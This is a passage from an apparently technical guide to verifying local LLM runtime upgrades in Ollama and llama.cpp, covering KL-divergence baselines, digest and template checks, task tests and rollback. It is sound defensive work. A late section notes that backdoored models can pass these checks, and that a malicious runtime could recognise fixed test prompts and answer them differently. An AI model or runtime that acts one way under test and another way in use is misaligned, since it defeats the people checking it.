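To set a sensible tolerance, the user first compares the old version with itself, running the comparison twice before upgrading. The result shows how much variation comes from the computer and the tool. It won't always be zero, because llama.cpp rounds the saved scores to save space. That rounding alone produced a KL divergence of about 0.00055 in the tests above. In another test, with a different processor and build, two 16-bit formats of the same model differed by only 0.000025, so the baseline has to come from the user's own machine.

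For the upgrade itself, llama.cpp's figures suggest rough limits:

- **Below 0.001:** less than the effect of 8-bit quantization on Llama 3. A change in the order of the arithmetic is a sufficient explanation.
- **From 0.001 to 0.01:** worth checking against the release notes, especially after a change of engine or graphics driver.
- **Above 0.01:** about the effect of 5-bit quantization or more. The user should find the cause before accepting the upgrade.

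These limits are only a starting point, because they come from one older model. The average can also hide a fault that affects few tokens. Even without a fault, the worst token in the comparison of the two 16-bit formats had a KL divergence of 0.012, almost 500 times the average. Users should therefore also save the largest values from the old version and look at the text around any new extremes.

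### The procedure, in order

1. **Record the old state.** Before upgrading, write down the versions of the runtime, its engine and the graphics driver. Save the digests of all manifests and blobs, the template, the sampling settings and the context length. Run the tests in steps 4 and 5 on the old version and keep the results.
2. **Recompute the digests.** Compare the blobs by digest and the manifests by model name.
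3. **Compare the template and settings.** In Ollama, `ollama show --modelfile` followed by the model's name prints both. Save the output before and after, and compare the two files. Ollama also reports how many tokens each prompt contained, and this number should stay the same for the same prompt.
4. **Compare next-token probabilities.** Use about 20 fixed prompts. Include a long one, one with a system message, one with tool definitions and one with unusual characters.
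5. **Run task tests.** Use the same programs and settings as in daily work. Include every task that an earlier version got wrong.
6. **Accept the upgrade or roll it back.**

The order matters because each step rules out causes for the next.

| What differs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A digest | A format conversion, a damaged file, an unnoticed model update or tampering |
| The template or a setting | A new model version or a new default in the runtime |
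| The number of tokens in a prompt | The tokenizer or the runtime's formatting code |
| Probabilities, slightly, on most prompts | The order of the arithmetic |
| Probabilities, strongly, on most prompts | A fault in the tokenizer, the engine's calculations or its reading of quantized weights |
| Probabilities on long prompts only | The context limit or the way the engine represents token positions |
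| Task results only | Sampling, the parser or the thinking setting |

*MemVanta* (2026), which describes a runtime for GGUF models on ordinary processors, recommends much the same comparison of scores with a trusted runtime. It lists tokenizer mismatches, position errors, normalization mistakes and quantization bugs as causes of large differences. Step 4 might have missed the Nemotron fault, since a broken parser doesn't affect the probabilities, but step 5 would have exposed it if the tasks included several tool calls.

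Users should test every model they rely on, even if the release notes mention only one. *RTP-LLM* (2026), on the inference engine that Alibaba uses, points out that changing a shared component for one model can affect others. The engine's developers therefore retest the existing models that use the component.

For the task tests, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases, including earlier failures. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not break a requirement, for example by introducing a factual error or weakening a refusal.

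Running the same tasks on both versions makes a small test more informative, because only the tasks with different results count. Suppose the results differ on ten of 100 tasks, with the new version failing nine of the ten and the old version failing one. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, whereas a split of six and four could easily be chance. If answers vary between runs, the user should repeat the tasks that differ before counting them.

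### A backdoor passes all of these checks

The procedure compares a model with its earlier state, so it misses a backdoor that predates the first digest unless a task test happens to contain the trigger.

A malicious runtime could also pass tests of the model's answers, either by calculating every answer correctly while copying passwords in the background or by detecting the fixed test prompts and treating them differently. Checking the runtime's digest or signature is a better defence against this.

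Ordinary errors can also survive. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) notes that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". If the old version used a faulty template, comparing old and new outputs will flag an upgrade that fixes the template and pass one that keeps it.

### Accepting or rolling back

An unexplained change in a file's digest is a reason to stop using the model until the user finds the cause or restores a known copy. Rolling back the runtime alone would not repair a changed file. If the probabilities differ only slightly and the task test results are no worse, the user can accept the upgrade and save the new results as the next baseline.

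Users can fix many other differences more simply than by rolling back. If an upgrade changes the default temperature or context length, they can set the old value explicitly. The change in Ollama 0.40.14 would not have affected programs that always send their own sampling settings.

Rolling back makes sense when a task fails clearly more often and no setting fixes it. After reinstalling the old version, the user should repeat the tests. If the old results don't return, something else has changed, such as the graphics driver. Ollama's automatic downloads must also be off, or the faulty version may come back.

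The old version may have published security flaws, though the Nemotron user's choice, 0.24.0, already had the fix for Bleeding Llama. If the only working version has a serious flaw in its network code, the user should limit it to connections from the same computer or switch to a different model or runtime.

A rollback should also be temporary. Ollama 0.40.18 is already available, and new versions have been released every few days. The user can add the failed request to the fixed set of tests and run it on each new version. If the fault used to occur in one request out of ten, 29 consecutive runs without it are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that it has become rarer.
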